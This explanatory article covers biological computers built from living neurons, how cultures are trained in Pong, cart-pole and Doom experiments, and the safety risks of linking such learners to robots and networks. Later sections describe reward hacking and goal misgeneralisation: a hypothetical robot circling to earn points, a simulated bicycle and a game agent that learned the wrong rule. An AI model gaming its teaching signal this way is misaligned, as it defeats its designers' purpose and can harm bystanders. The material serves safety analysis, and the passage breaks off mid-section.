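# Safety risks of connecting biological computers and other learning systems to the internet and physical devices

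## Computers made with living neurons, and why connecting them raises a question

A biological computer uses living cells, here usually neurons, to process information. The neurons grow on a chip fitted with electrodes. Ordinary software sends them small electrical pulses, records the pulses they fire in return, and turns that activity into an output such as a move in a video game. The two leading companies are Cortical Labs in Melbourne and FinalSpark in Switzerland. Both let outside researchers run experiments on living human neurons over the internet, and Cortical Labs has also used such a device to steer a robot dog.

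The usual argument for the technology is that it could use far less electricity. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) compares the roughly 20 watts used by a human brain with the 21 megawatts used by Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2022, though only as an illustration. The paper also argues that brains learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Learning also makes these devices a safety concern, because a system that learns can come to behave in ways its designer never specified. Software that learns from rewards raises the same problem, and researchers know much more about how such software goes wrong than about how living tissue might.

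### From a blood sample to a chip

The neurons begin as skin or blood cells from a donor. Technicians treat these cells with chemical factors that return them to a state in which they can become almost any cell type. Biologists call them induced pluripotent stem cells, and further treatment turns them into neurons. The process takes months. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) shows mature neurons after 90 days, while *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the cells take about a year to mature into small balls of brain tissue.

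A neural culture is a group of neurons living outside a body. A flat culture is a thin layer of cells spread over a chip. A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional culture whose cells arrange themselves into something like the early structure of a developing brain. According to Hindustan Times' *Spark notes*, an organoid typically has between tens of thousands and a few million cells, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

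Smirnova and colleagues prefer organoids for computing and consider flat cultures a poor copy of the living organ. Organoids pack cells more densely, form layers, can grow the fatty insulation that surrounds nerve fibres, and show complex rhythms of electrical activity. Flat cultures have a practical advantage because a flat chip can reach cells all across the layer, but touches a ball-shaped organoid only where it rests on the chip. The programme that Smirnova and colleagues set out includes shells of electrodes that enclose the organoid. Coverage of the field often blurs the distinction between organoids and flat cultures. Spichak, for instance, calls a flat culture a "2D organoid".

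The culture sits on a chip with an array of electrodes that both record from the neurons and stimulate them. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes the array in Cortical Labs' current machine, which has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, in an area of eight square millimetres. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the array registers a brief change in voltage called a spike. The user receives each spike as an electrode number and a time, and can send back pulses of a certain strength, rate and duration.

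Only the interface software, a conventional program that a person writes, links those pulses and spikes to a game, a robot or anything else. It turns events into stimulation and neural activity into commands, so the same burst of spikes could move a paddle under one program and open a valve under another.

### One signal round the loop

Most of these experiments use a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change its surroundings and those changes return to it as input. Zhou and colleagues at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe describe one in enough detail to trace a single signal through the whole loop. In their task, a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid has to find "food" using an "odour" that is strongest near the food. A neural culture supplies the agent's moves.

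1. **The event.** Food appears on the grid. The software reduces the agent's situation to one number: −1 if the odour is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest ahead, 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind.
2. **The stimulation.** The software converts that number into a rate of electrical pulses. In the settings that worked best, the lowest rate was 4 pulses a second and the highest was between 40 and 80.
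3. **The neural response.** The neurons fire, partly because of the pulses and partly of their own accord, and the array detects the spikes.
4. **The command.** The software counts spikes in three regions of the array, which the researchers have assigned to "forward", "left" and "right". It compares each count with that region's usual background activity and carries out the move whose region stands out most.
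5. **The changed event.** The agent moves or turns, the odour reading changes with it, and the new reading sets the next round of pulses.

This computer is slow, since the stimulation for one move works out to two to four seconds in the best settings. After each move, the software also delivers a teaching signal, the feedback that shapes what a system learns. The culture receives five regular bursts of pulses if the move earned a reward, and pulses at random times and places if it did not. Either signal lasts twice as long as the interaction before it. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes the same basic circuit of encoded game state, decoded movement and structured feedback in DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which a flat culture played the video game Pong.

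Zhou and colleagues also write the circuit as a formula, and it is useful for seeing where the learning happens:

*y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*)))

Here *x* is the event, *e* encodes it into pulses, *b* is whatever the tissue does with the pulses, and *d* decodes spikes into a command, *y*. A score for *y* determines the feedback, which alters *b*. The researchers hold *e* and *d* fixed during a trial, so if the agent gets better at finding food, the tissue must have changed.

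Their formula also allows for the tissue's state to drift without outside input, because living neurons keep firing and rewiring. Switching off the teaching signal therefore does not freeze a culture the way a programmer can freeze software.

### The CL1 and the Neuroplatform in late 2026

Cortical Labs sells a biological computer called the CL1, a sealed unit with a flat culture of neurons on an electrode array. Its life-support system regulates gas and temperature and filters waste. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the CL1 costs about $35,000, or $20,000 a unit for buyers who fill a rack, and that its neurons live for up to six months under ideal conditions. Whatever a culture has learned is lost when the cells die.

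Published cell counts for the CL1 differ by a factor of four. Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026), an agency report, gives about 200,000, and the company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, says no more than 200,000 in unwire.hk's *新加坡研真人腦細胞做晶片* (2026). *Evaluating Encoding Strategies*, which describes experiments run remotely on CL1s, gives about 800,000. Jacobs gives the same figure for the 2022 Pong culture, so the larger number may have been carried over from there, but nobody has publicly reconciled the two counts.

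Customers can buy the hardware and grow their own cells, use a CL1 remotely, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. Remote use requires only a browser and some Python code. Cortical Labs advertises the service on its *Cortical Cloud* page as "inherently network-enabled", meaning external sensors and other sources can exchange data with the system in real time. According to unwire.hk, which draws on Singapore's *Straits Times*, renting one unit costs $2,200 a month, and the company has 120 units in Melbourne and about 20 paying customers, mainly in robotics and games research.

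Another 20 units have been running at the National University of Singapore since 16 July 2026. Cortical Labs hopes to expand that site to as many as 1,000 units, subject to regulatory approval and to tests of safety and energy efficiency. The company says one unit uses about 25 watts. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports this figure but notes that the partners' own announcement included no energy figures. Efficiency also depends on how much useful work the machine does, which so far is very little.

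Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs told the agency that in the Doom demonstration, the cultures at first walked into walls and shot at them, and only later began to target enemies more regularly. Even then, one demon took several attempts. The cells cannot yet produce consistent, programmable results, and a culture that does well one day may do badly the next. In October 2026 the company presented a partial remedy called HIVE, which links 15 CL1s so that good cultures make up for poor ones. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* reports the company's own preliminary results, in which accuracy on a symbol-recognition test rose from around 80% to 99% when seven units worked together.

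FinalSpark's Neuroplatform is a laboratory that researchers use remotely. Mehr News' *مغز جایگزین تراشه رایانشی شد* describes it as having 16 organoids containing neurons, four to an array, with electrodes that both stimulate and record. Spichak reports that by 2023 FinalSpark had become the first company to offer this kind of remote access for research. It gave nine universities free use of the platform and also admits other researchers. Users write Python code to stimulate the organoids and read their responses, and the hardware can deliver chemicals as well as electrical pulses. Spichak gives no cell count, lifespan or price for the Neuroplatform, so it can't be compared closely with the CL1.

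FinalSpark has also connected a large language model to the platform, and the model can run experiments on the organoids without a person writing the code. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told Spichak that the model's experiments were similar in quality to what researchers would have achieved with the same tools.

### Why the connection matters

Smirnova and colleagues coined the name "organoid intelligence" for a research programme that would go well beyond games. They want to train organoids with increasingly complex inputs and outputs, and they envisage organoids "connected with real-world sensors and output devices, and ultimately with each other". In 2023 they knew of no relevant work that used organoids as learning systems. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues cited a report of goal-directed learning in organoids.

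Modest versions of most of the plan, meanwhile, already exist for flat cultures. HIVE links cultures to each other, and the cloud service offers the link to sensors. The robot dog is a limited output device. It has actuators, which are parts such as motors, valves or heaters that turn a signal into a physical effect. Infobae's *Crean un perro robot controlado por neuronas humanas vivas* (2026) reports that a program translates the culture's activity into orders for the dog, the dog moves towards a target on a simple map, and the result of each movement shapes the next stimulation. The dog could not walk down a real street. Brett Kagan, the company's co-founder and chief executive, calls it a simple demonstration that progress in biological systems can carry over to the real world.

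DayOne (2026), the data-centre operator that hosts the company's Singapore site, reports in its announcement of the site that Chong also wants to explore commercial uses including humanoid robotics, cybersecurity, fraud detection and drug discovery. The first three would let a learning system's outputs affect machines, networks or people's money.

While the grid is simulated, a bad move loses a few points. Once the output drives a motor or sends traffic over a network, what could the system do while learning to get its teaching signal, and what would stop it?

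Goal-directed learning, the kind at issue here, is a lasting change in behaviour that improves a chosen outcome because of feedback about that outcome. The experiment's designer chooses the goal. The definition does not imply awareness or intention, and it applies to both a culture of neurons in a dish and a program on a server.

Unconstrained learning is learning with no separate limit on which actions may be tried, what may be affected or how long learning continues. The culture in the grid is heavily constrained. It has three possible moves, which affect only a simulation, and each trial ends after at most 150 steps. But these limits are all in the software and the design of the task, so an engineer who connected the same culture to a machine would have to build them again.

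Public discussion tends to run together three separate matters: whether such a system learns, whether it is conscious, and whether it is dangerous.

Experiments can test whether it learns. Zhou and colleagues found that, with the best settings, the agent's moves agreed more and more with the odour reading over five episodes. Agreement stayed roughly flat when they shuffled which regions were assigned to which moves, or used the nutrient fluid without neurons, which is good evidence that the tissue was responsible for the improvement. With the worst settings, agreement fell, so those cultures were changing too, but not in a way that helped with the task.

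Politis' *Έρχονται υπολογιστές κατασκευασμένοι από ανθρώπινο εγκεφαλικό ιστό*, which relays an article from The Conversation, reports that experts agree present organoids are not conscious or close to it. It adds that many scientists found the language of sentience around the Pong experiment exaggerated and misleading. Smirnova and colleagues also warn that words such as "sentience" and "intelligence" do not transfer directly to simple cell cultures. The Singapore team, according to unwire.hk, holds that its system is not conscious and therefore raises no moral controversy. That conclusion is premature, because a lack of consciousness may answer the worry that the culture could suffer, but it doesn't affect whether the device could hurt somebody.

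Danger depends on what a system's outputs can reach and how much harm a mistake there could do. A faulty heater can burn a house down even though it doesn't learn, and a culture of neurons that played Doom very well would hurt nobody as long as the game was its only output. Learning adds to the danger because the system's behaviour keeps changing after the designer has tested it, and the teaching signal strongly influences how it changes.

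## How a neural culture is trained towards a goal

When an animal finds food, certain regions of its brain release dopamine, a chemical that helps to strengthen the behaviour that led to the food. A culture of cortical neurons has no such regions. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, gives this as one reason why training neurons in a dish has been less successful than training live animals. To get a particular behaviour from a culture, an experimenter has to use electrical pulses and decide where to send them, in what pattern, and when to stop.

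### Stopping the stimulus when the right response appears

In 2001 the neuroscientists Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom showed that a neural culture can be trained just by stopping electrical stimulation when it gives the desired response. They grew cortical neurons from newborn rats on an electrode array and chose one electrode where they wanted spikes about 50 milliseconds after a pulse elsewhere in the culture. They sent a pulse every one to three seconds until this response appeared, then stopped for five minutes before starting again. Over repeated rounds, the cultures needed fewer pulses to produce the response.

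Shahaf and Marom reported selective learning, meaning that the chosen response grew stronger rather than activity in general. This matters because a culture that had only become more excitable would also have reached the target sooner.

The repeated pulses presumably keep altering the connections between neurons until an alteration happens to produce the target response. The pulses then stop, so that alteration survives. Robbins and colleagues note that later researchers formalised this kind of training as "learning by stimulation avoidance". Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't require the culture to like or dislike anything.

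### Pong, with a different stimulus for a hit and a miss

DishBrain, the Pong experiment, used a more elaborate teaching signal. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on flat cultures of either about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos or roughly a million human cells grown from stem cells.

1. Eight electrodes told the culture where the ball was. The choice of electrode gave the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, added more detail about its position.
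2. The software measured activity in two "motor regions" that the researchers had marked out beforehand. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the software sent pulses through all the electrodes at once, at a rate of 100 a second, for a tenth of a second. The game then carried on.
4. If the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses at 150 millivolts and 5 a second. The ball then restarted in a random direction.

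Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. Of the 399 sessions, 239 used a total of 20 cultures that could play the full game. The other sessions were controls, which used arrays holding nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, or a program that moved the paddle at random.

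Only the cultures that played in full improved. The improvement had a *t* value of 10.44 for human cells and 6.15 for mouse cells, where *t* compares the size of a change with the noise in the data. These results are statistically strong, but *t* doesn't measure how well the cultures played. In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group. More paddle movement can't explain the result, because the random program moved the paddle more than the cultures did and didn't benefit. Electrically inactive human kidney cells, tested as a further control, also showed no learning.

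Other measures gave mixed results. The human cultures began the session performing worse than the empty arrays, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end they had more rallies of over three hits than the random program, but not significantly more than the empty arrays or the cultures playing blind. The mouse cultures had more long rallies than any of the controls, but they missed the opening ball about as often as the empty arrays.

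The learning didn't reliably last from one session to the next. When Kagan and colleagues tested cultures over several days, the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time.

A follow-up experiment in the same paper tested which part of the feedback mattered, over three days and 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual feedback. For others, a miss was followed by a pause without pulses, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. In a third condition, the ball kept bouncing after a miss, so missing had no consequence. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. The cultures that got a silent pause still did better than those in the third condition.

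So information about the ball was not enough by itself. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes later work by Habibollahi and colleagues that supports this. In a similar Pong set-up, structured input brought cultures closer to "criticality", a balance point at which activity neither dies out nor spreads through the whole network. Even near that point, cultures needed feedback about the task to learn.

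### Why unpredictable pulses might teach anything

Kagan and colleagues chose this feedback because of a theory, the free energy principle, which their co-author Karl Friston first formulated. According to Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, the theory holds that brains and other biological systems minimise the long-term average of surprise in their exchanges with the world. Surprise here is a quantity rather than a feeling:

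surprise = −ln *p*(observation)

The *p* is the probability that the system's internal model gives to what it observes, and a less probable observation has a higher surprise.

Suppose the same pattern of pulses always follows a hit, and the culture's internal model has come to expect it with certainty. Then *p* = 1, and the surprise is −ln 1 = 0. Suppose also that a miss brings one of 100 equally likely patterns. Each pattern has a probability of 0.01, so the surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A culture that hits half the balls has an average surprise of 2.3 per ball. If it improves to hitting three quarters, the average falls to 1.15. On this theory, the fall in average surprise drives the learning.

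A system can't compute its surprise directly, because it doesn't know everything that could have caused its input. The theory therefore uses a stand-in, variational free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(observation) + *D*

*D* measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of its input are from the best beliefs it could have formed from that input. It is never negative, so *F* is never lower than the surprise. If *D* were 0.5 after the miss in the example, *F* would be about 5.1. Lowering *F* therefore lowers the upper limit on surprise. A system can lower *F* by revising its beliefs until they predict the input better, or by acting so that the input becomes what it predicted. A "belief" here is a statistical property of the network, and the theory doesn't require it to be conscious.

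In Pong, the random pulses follow no pattern, so the culture can't learn to predict them. It can only make them rarer, by hitting the ball.

To test the theory, the researchers measured the information entropy of the neurons' firing, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable the firing was. As they expected, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. I think this is weak evidence for the theory, because random pulses would make the firing more varied in almost any network that responds to pulses, whether or not it minimises anything.

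The results with silent pauses are also hard for the theory to explain. Firing varied more after a silent pause than after random pulses, yet the cultures learned less with the pauses. Kagan and colleagues say their results support the theory but are not conclusive.

### The dispute over what the Pong cultures learned

Much of the public argument has been about terminology. In 2023, Fuat Balci and colleagues published a letter in *Neuron* disputing the claims of intelligence and sentience in the Pong paper, which had appeared in the same journal. Kagan and colleagues defended their terms in a reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*.

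The paper defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Milford and colleagues call this a rather minimal definition, and note that Kagan's team later distinguished sharply between sentience in this sense and consciousness. The critics still have a point, because few readers will have a technical definition in mind. Barnes (2026), for example, quotes the definition in *The disembodied brain cells playing video games* and wrongly concludes that the researchers have admitted to making something "in some sense, aware".

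What the cultures learned to do matters more for safety. Stimulation avoidance is a simpler explanation than the free energy principle. Each miss triggered four seconds of disruptive pulses, which may have kept changing the network until it settled into activity that triggered fewer of them. On this account, the culture needs no model of the ball or tendency to minimise surprise. It learns whatever ends or prevents a stimulus, and the experimenters set up the game so that playing well prevented the pulses.

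The experiment's design makes the two explanations hard to separate. Barnes reports that the pulses after a success were 75 millivolts, half the strength of those after a miss. The stimulus for a miss also lasted 40 times as long. If cultures learn to avoid that stimulus, the cause could be its unpredictability, strength or duration.

The results with silent pauses count against the simplest form of stimulation avoidance. If a culture learned only to avoid pulses, it should have learned to miss when a miss stopped all pulses. Instead, these cultures outperformed those for which a miss had no consequence. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the random restart, which made the ball's movement harder to predict after a miss even without random pulses. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a difference between groups, because the cultures that received silent pauses didn't improve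 significantly over the session.

Kagan and colleagues also offer an explanation based on ordinary changes to synapses, the connections between neurons. The rapid pulses after a hit may stabilise the connections just used, while the irregular pulses after a miss disrupt them. Kagan and colleagues regard this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy principle, but it could equally be an alternative to the principle, since it does not depend on surprise.

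As a better control, researchers could record the pulses that one culture receives while playing and deliver them to a second culture, whose own activity has no effect on the pulses. If both cultures changed in the same way, the change would be due to the pulses alone and not to the link between action and consequence. Kagan and colleagues suggest testing stimulation decoupled from the environment, and they call their conclusions on this point tentative because the pulses differed between their control conditions.

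Another reason to want stricter controls comes from an experiment that Robbins and colleagues cite, in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer containing no cells, also improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. Improvement at Pong therefore doesn't show by itself that anything brain-like is going on. The Pong cultures improved where cell-free arrays did not, which is good evidence that living neurons made a difference in that set-up, but it doesn't show how.

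### Balancing a pole with chosen pulses

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, instead used a program to find which pulses helped. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* says the research was inspired by work Steve Potter did decades earlier at Caltech and Georgia Tech. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, from 2008, says cultures are appealing for this kind of research because they are simpler and easier to control than animals and have no attention or drives to confuse the results.

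The Santa Cruz team used organoids grown from mouse stem cells. The task was cart-pole, a standard test for control systems, in which a simulated cart must move left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The team published the study in *Cell Reports* in 2026, but the settings below come from the December 2024 preprint.

Before training, the software recorded the organoid's activity to locate neurons. It then sent each one 50 pulses to see which others responded. The researchers used these responses to pick two neurons as inputs and two as outputs, preferring pairs in which a pulse to the input reliably triggered the output. They set aside another group of neurons to receive the training pulses.

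During an attempt, the two inputs receive pulses at rates that depend on the pole's angle from vertical, θ:

*f*₁ = 49(0.15 − sin θ)²

*f*₂ = 49(0.15 + sin θ)²

With the pole upright, both rates are about 1.1 pulses a second. The attempt ends at a tilt of 16 degrees, where one rate is about 8.9 and the other about 0.8. (The preprint gives the factor as 7, but the rates it reports require 7 squared.) Before each push on the cart, the software reads the neurons for 200 or 300 milliseconds. It then converts the difference in firing between the two outputs into a push of up to 10 newtons in either direction.

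After each attempt, the software compares the average balancing time over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If the recent average is lower, it sends a 0.3-second burst of training pulses. Otherwise it sends nothing. Because the bursts come only between attempts, they can affect the cart only by changing how the organoid responds next time.

In "random" training the software picks five training neurons by chance. In "adaptive" training it picks two, using reinforcement learning, a method that favours choices that good results have followed. Each training neuron has a value, *V*, which the software updates after every attempt:

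new *V* = *V* + 0.3(*R* − *V*)*E*

*R* is the time balanced in seconds. *E* measures how recently the software stimulated that neuron. It goes up by 1 when the software selects the neuron, and shrinks to 30% of its previous size with each attempt. Suppose a neuron has a value of 12 and an *E* of 1 because it has just received its first burst. If the organoid then balances the pole for 20 seconds, the neuron's value rises to 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 14.4. A neuron that the software has not stimulated for a long time has an *E* near zero, so its value barely changes. The higher a neuron's value, the more likely the software is to choose it again.

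An ordinary program and the tissue are therefore both learning. The program learns which pulses tend to help, and the tissue changes in response to them. The program tracks the score, and the organoid receives only pulses. But the program can't balance the pole, so any control the organoid shows during an attempt must come from the tissue and the fixed rules that connect it to the cart.

### What "46% success" means

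UC Santa Cruz reports a "winning" rate of 46% for adaptive training, against 4.5% for random training. These are percentages of training cycles, not of the organoids' individual attempts to keep the pole up. A cycle is 15 minutes of repeated attempts, usually followed by 45 minutes of rest. Robbins and colleagues call a cycle "proficient" if its 90th-percentile balancing time is above 20.5 seconds, which means that only about one attempt in ten has to last longer than that.

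The threshold comes from simulations of controllers that push the cart at random, and it marks the top 1% of what the best of them achieved. Random pushes would therefore rarely produce a proficient cycle, but such a cycle does not mean that the organoid had mastered the task.

The headline also compares two kinds of experiment. The 4.5% comes from alternating experiments, in which the team switched between no training, random training and adaptive training from one cycle to the next. The 46% comes from continuous experiments, which used adaptive training throughout. The preprint's figures are below, with the number of proficient cycles calculated from the percentages.

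| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with the others | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive throughout | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The fairest comparison is between 22.8% and 4.4%, a fivefold difference rather than tenfold. This is still a large effect, and the cycles' 90th-percentile balancing times also differed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.001). ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* covers the published version and gives nearly the same figures (2.3%, 4.4% and 46%), so the result seems to have changed little since the preprint.

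The random training also helps to test stimulation avoidance, because it too delivered pulses when performance fell and withheld them when performance rose, yet it produced only three proficient cycles out of 68. Random training did beat no training when the team compared the cycles' 90th-percentile balancing times instead of counting proficient cycles (*p* = 0.031), so even randomly placed pulses seem to have had some effect. Most of the gain, though, seems to have come from choosing the right neurons. This remains uncertain because random training stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive training two, so the two differed in the size of the signal as well as in how the software chose it.

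Some of the success came from the organoids' initial wiring. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds in its first cycle, the researchers chose different input and output neurons. How strongly the chosen neurons were connected before training accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance across experiments. The statistics also treat each cycle as independent, although the preprint's cycles came from only 16 organoids and good cycles tended to cluster. The data record for *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, 2025) lists 19 organoids for the final paper but the same number of cycles as the preprint, 432.

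The published study added a test with NBQX and APV, drugs that block receptors for glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite each other. A figure caption in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that the drugs abolished the learning. This result rules out an explanation like the hydrogel's, in which the material improves without any signalling between cells. It is weaker evidence that learning itself depends on those receptors, because the drugs also interrupt signals that an organoid needs to control the cart at all.

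After a 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, suggests that organoids with several brain regions may be needed for longer-lasting improvement. The preprint also reports good and bad spells that lasted for hours, so the tissue did not simply reset. The same pair of training pulses could improve performance at one time and worsen it at another, depending on the state of the network. Anyone who trains such tissue therefore has to keep checking whether the training signal still helps.

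### What the neurons did in Doom

Doom is much harder than Pong because the player has to move through corridors, turn, find enemies and shoot them. According to Barnes, more than 40 million people have watched Cortical Labs' 2026 clip of human neurons playing it. Kagan told Barnes that the cells "play a lot like a beginner who's never seen a computer". He said they can shoot, spin and seek out enemies, and that they are learning, even though they die a lot in the game.

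Barnes describes the same feedback settings that the Pong experiment used. A success triggers a brief, regular burst through eight electrodes, and a missed shot triggers four seconds of random pulses. He gives no scores, session length or comparison with a run without cells, so the clip is a demonstration and can't support the kind of conclusion that the Pong and cart-pole experiments can.

The neurons received pulses and fired spikes. Conventional software ran the game, drew the corridors, tracked the enemies and decided which shots had missed. It also reduced each scene to pulses on a few electrodes and translated the spikes into moving, turning and shooting. Eight electrodes can't carry anything like the picture on the screen, so the cells never saw Doom as a viewer of the clip does.

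How much the neurons contribute depends on how that translation works. If the software locates the nearest enemy and sends pulses that mean "left", the tissue only has to relay that signal to the region that turns the player left. The tissue would really be responding, but the software would have done most of the enemy detection. If the translation adapts during training, the player could improve even while the tissue stays the same. The grid experiment by Zhou and colleagues avoided this second problem by holding both translation steps fixed. Researchers could run the same test on Doom by freezing the software, replacing the living culture with an empty array or recorded spikes, and counting how many enemies the player still hits.

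## When the teaching signal and the purpose differ

In the Pong and cart-pole experiments, a good score was nearly the same thing as good play. A robot in a building is harder to score because its owner wants it to cross a room without hurting anyone or breaking anything, and no sensor measures that. The engineer has to train the system on something a sensor can measure instead, such as bumps.

Training then strengthens whatever behaviour improves the measurement, whether or not the engineer wanted it. This can go wrong even if the learner doesn't plan ahead or intend anything.

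### A robot that learns to drive in circles

In a hypothetical example, an engineer connects a neural culture to a small robot with two driven wheels, meant to carry samples across a laboratory. Activity in one region of the electrode array turns the left wheel, and activity in another turns the right. A distance sensor sets the rate of the pulses the culture receives. Whenever the bumper registers a collision, the culture gets an unpredictable four-second burst, like the one the Pong cultures got for a miss.

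Careless driving, at three collisions a minute, triggers 3 × 4 = 12 seconds of bursts per minute. Perfect driving triggers none, but neither does spinning on the spot in an open patch of floor or never moving. The teaching signal is therefore the same whether a robot delivers every sample without colliding or avoids collisions and delivers nothing.

Suppose the engineer notices the spinning and rewards wheel movement with a brief, regular burst for every metre the wheels roll. We can compare behaviours by adding one point per metre and subtracting one point per second of unpredictable bursts. The points are only illustrative, because nobody knows how a culture would weigh one kind of burst against the other.

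| Behaviour | Wheel travel per minute | Unpredictable bursts per minute | Points | Samples delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 m | 0 s | 0 | None |
| Careless driving | 15 m | 12 s | 3 | Some |
| Careful driving | 12 m | 0 s | 12 | All |
| Circling in open space | 18 m | 0 s | 18 | None |

Before the engineer added the reward, circling and good driving earned the same score. Circling now scores higher because a circling robot never has to slow down for corners or stop at the bench, as a careful driver does. This is specification gaming, which means earning the teaching signal without doing what the designer wanted.

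A culture can also easily start circling by accident, because it only needs to fire steadily more in one motor region than in the other. Some real cultures have this imbalance. Kagan and colleagues found that Pong cultures with a large imbalance did no better than the controls. The ball in Pong arrives at different heights, so an imbalanced culture often misses it. On the robot, the same imbalance would earn points from the first minute, before the culture had learned anything.

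Rewarding progress towards the bench instead of wheel movement can also fail if the robot loses nothing for moving away. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles, because part of every lap brought it closer. Making the reward equal the distance to the bench before each move minus the distance after it prevents this. A lap that starts 10 metres from the bench, comes within 6 metres and returns to 10 then earns 4 points and loses 4, so the robot gains nothing by circling. But a robot that reached the bench and knocked the samples onto the floor would still receive the full reward.

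### Learning to avoid collisions by having them

The culture in the example gets an unpredictable burst only after the robot hits something, so the robot has to have some collisions before the culture can learn to avoid them. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem unsafe exploration. A learner has to try actions to find out which ones are bad, and some of them do damage.

At three collisions a minute, the robot would hit something 15 times in its first five minutes. It might do so again the next day if the culture relearned the task in each session, as the Pong cultures seemed to. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the human cultures started badly at Pong because of poor paddle control "or perhaps an exploratory behavior". Either would be harmless in Pong but could hurt someone standing next to a robot.

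Rare accidents are a bigger problem than frequent small ones. Suppose that one untrained move in a thousand does something serious, such as knocking a flask of acid off a bench. The culture that searched for food on a simulated grid took two to four seconds over each move. At that speed a robot makes 300 to 600 moves in a 20-minute session, and the chance of at least one serious accident in *n* moves is:

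1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 26% for 300 moves and 45% for 600. The accident would also teach the culture very little. If the bumper registered the flask at all, the culture would get the same four seconds of pulses it got for brushing against a chair leg.

### Damage that no sensor reports

A robot could deliver every sample without its bumper touching anything and still pull a power cable out of the wall. The teaching signal in the example depends only on collisions and movement. If two routes score equally and one runs over the cable, training doesn't teach the culture to avoid that route, and if that route scores higher, training favours it.

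Unlike the circling robot, this one makes its deliveries, so someone who checked only those would see nothing wrong. The engineer can add a penalty for cables once somebody notices the problem, but that penalty won't cover an open fire door or a puddle that the wheels spread across the floor.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper discusses a general penalty for changing the surroundings, so that the designer doesn't have to list every object the robot shouldn't disturb. If the penalty is too small, the robot will still knock over the vase, and if it is too large, the robot will score best by not moving at all.

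### The same robot in another building

Suppose the engineer has now fixed the reward, and the robot drives well in the laboratory where it learned. Its distance sensor bounces infrared light off the laboratory's white walls. The culture has learned to drive straight ahead when it receives slow pulses, because they have always meant a clear path. The next building has a glass door, which reflects little light back to the sensor, so the interface software sends slow pulses and the robot drives into the door.

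In the notation of the grid experiment, the software encodes an event *x* as pulses *e*(*x*). Here *e*(glass door) = *e*(clear corridor), so the neurons receive the same input in both cases and cannot distinguish them. More practice in the old laboratory would only make the robot more likely to drive into glass. Coarse encoding makes this confusion more likely. The three-number code in the grid experiment was enough for finding food on an empty grid, but it would not distinguish a table leg from a toddler.

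A learner can also acquire the wrong rule even when it can see everything it needs. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but in the training levels getting the coin and going right earned the same score, so nobody could tell from a perfect training score which of the two the program had learned.

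### The dark room objection

A parked robot also illustrates an old objection to the free energy principle, the theory that inspired the feedback in Pong. If brains minimise surprise, the best policy might be to avoid all input, yet people don't find a dark, silent room and stay in it.

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection through a conversation between a theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The theorist sets out a dilemma. If surprise depends only on the raw input, the theory implies that animals should sit in the dark, which they don't do. If surprise depends on whatever interpretation of the world an animal has, the theory can fit any behaviour and may be true by definition.

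The physicist, who is Friston, replies that surprise always depends on a model. He distinguishes two quantities:

*H*(*s*), the average unpredictability of the input *s* alone

*H*(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of that input for an agent with model *m*

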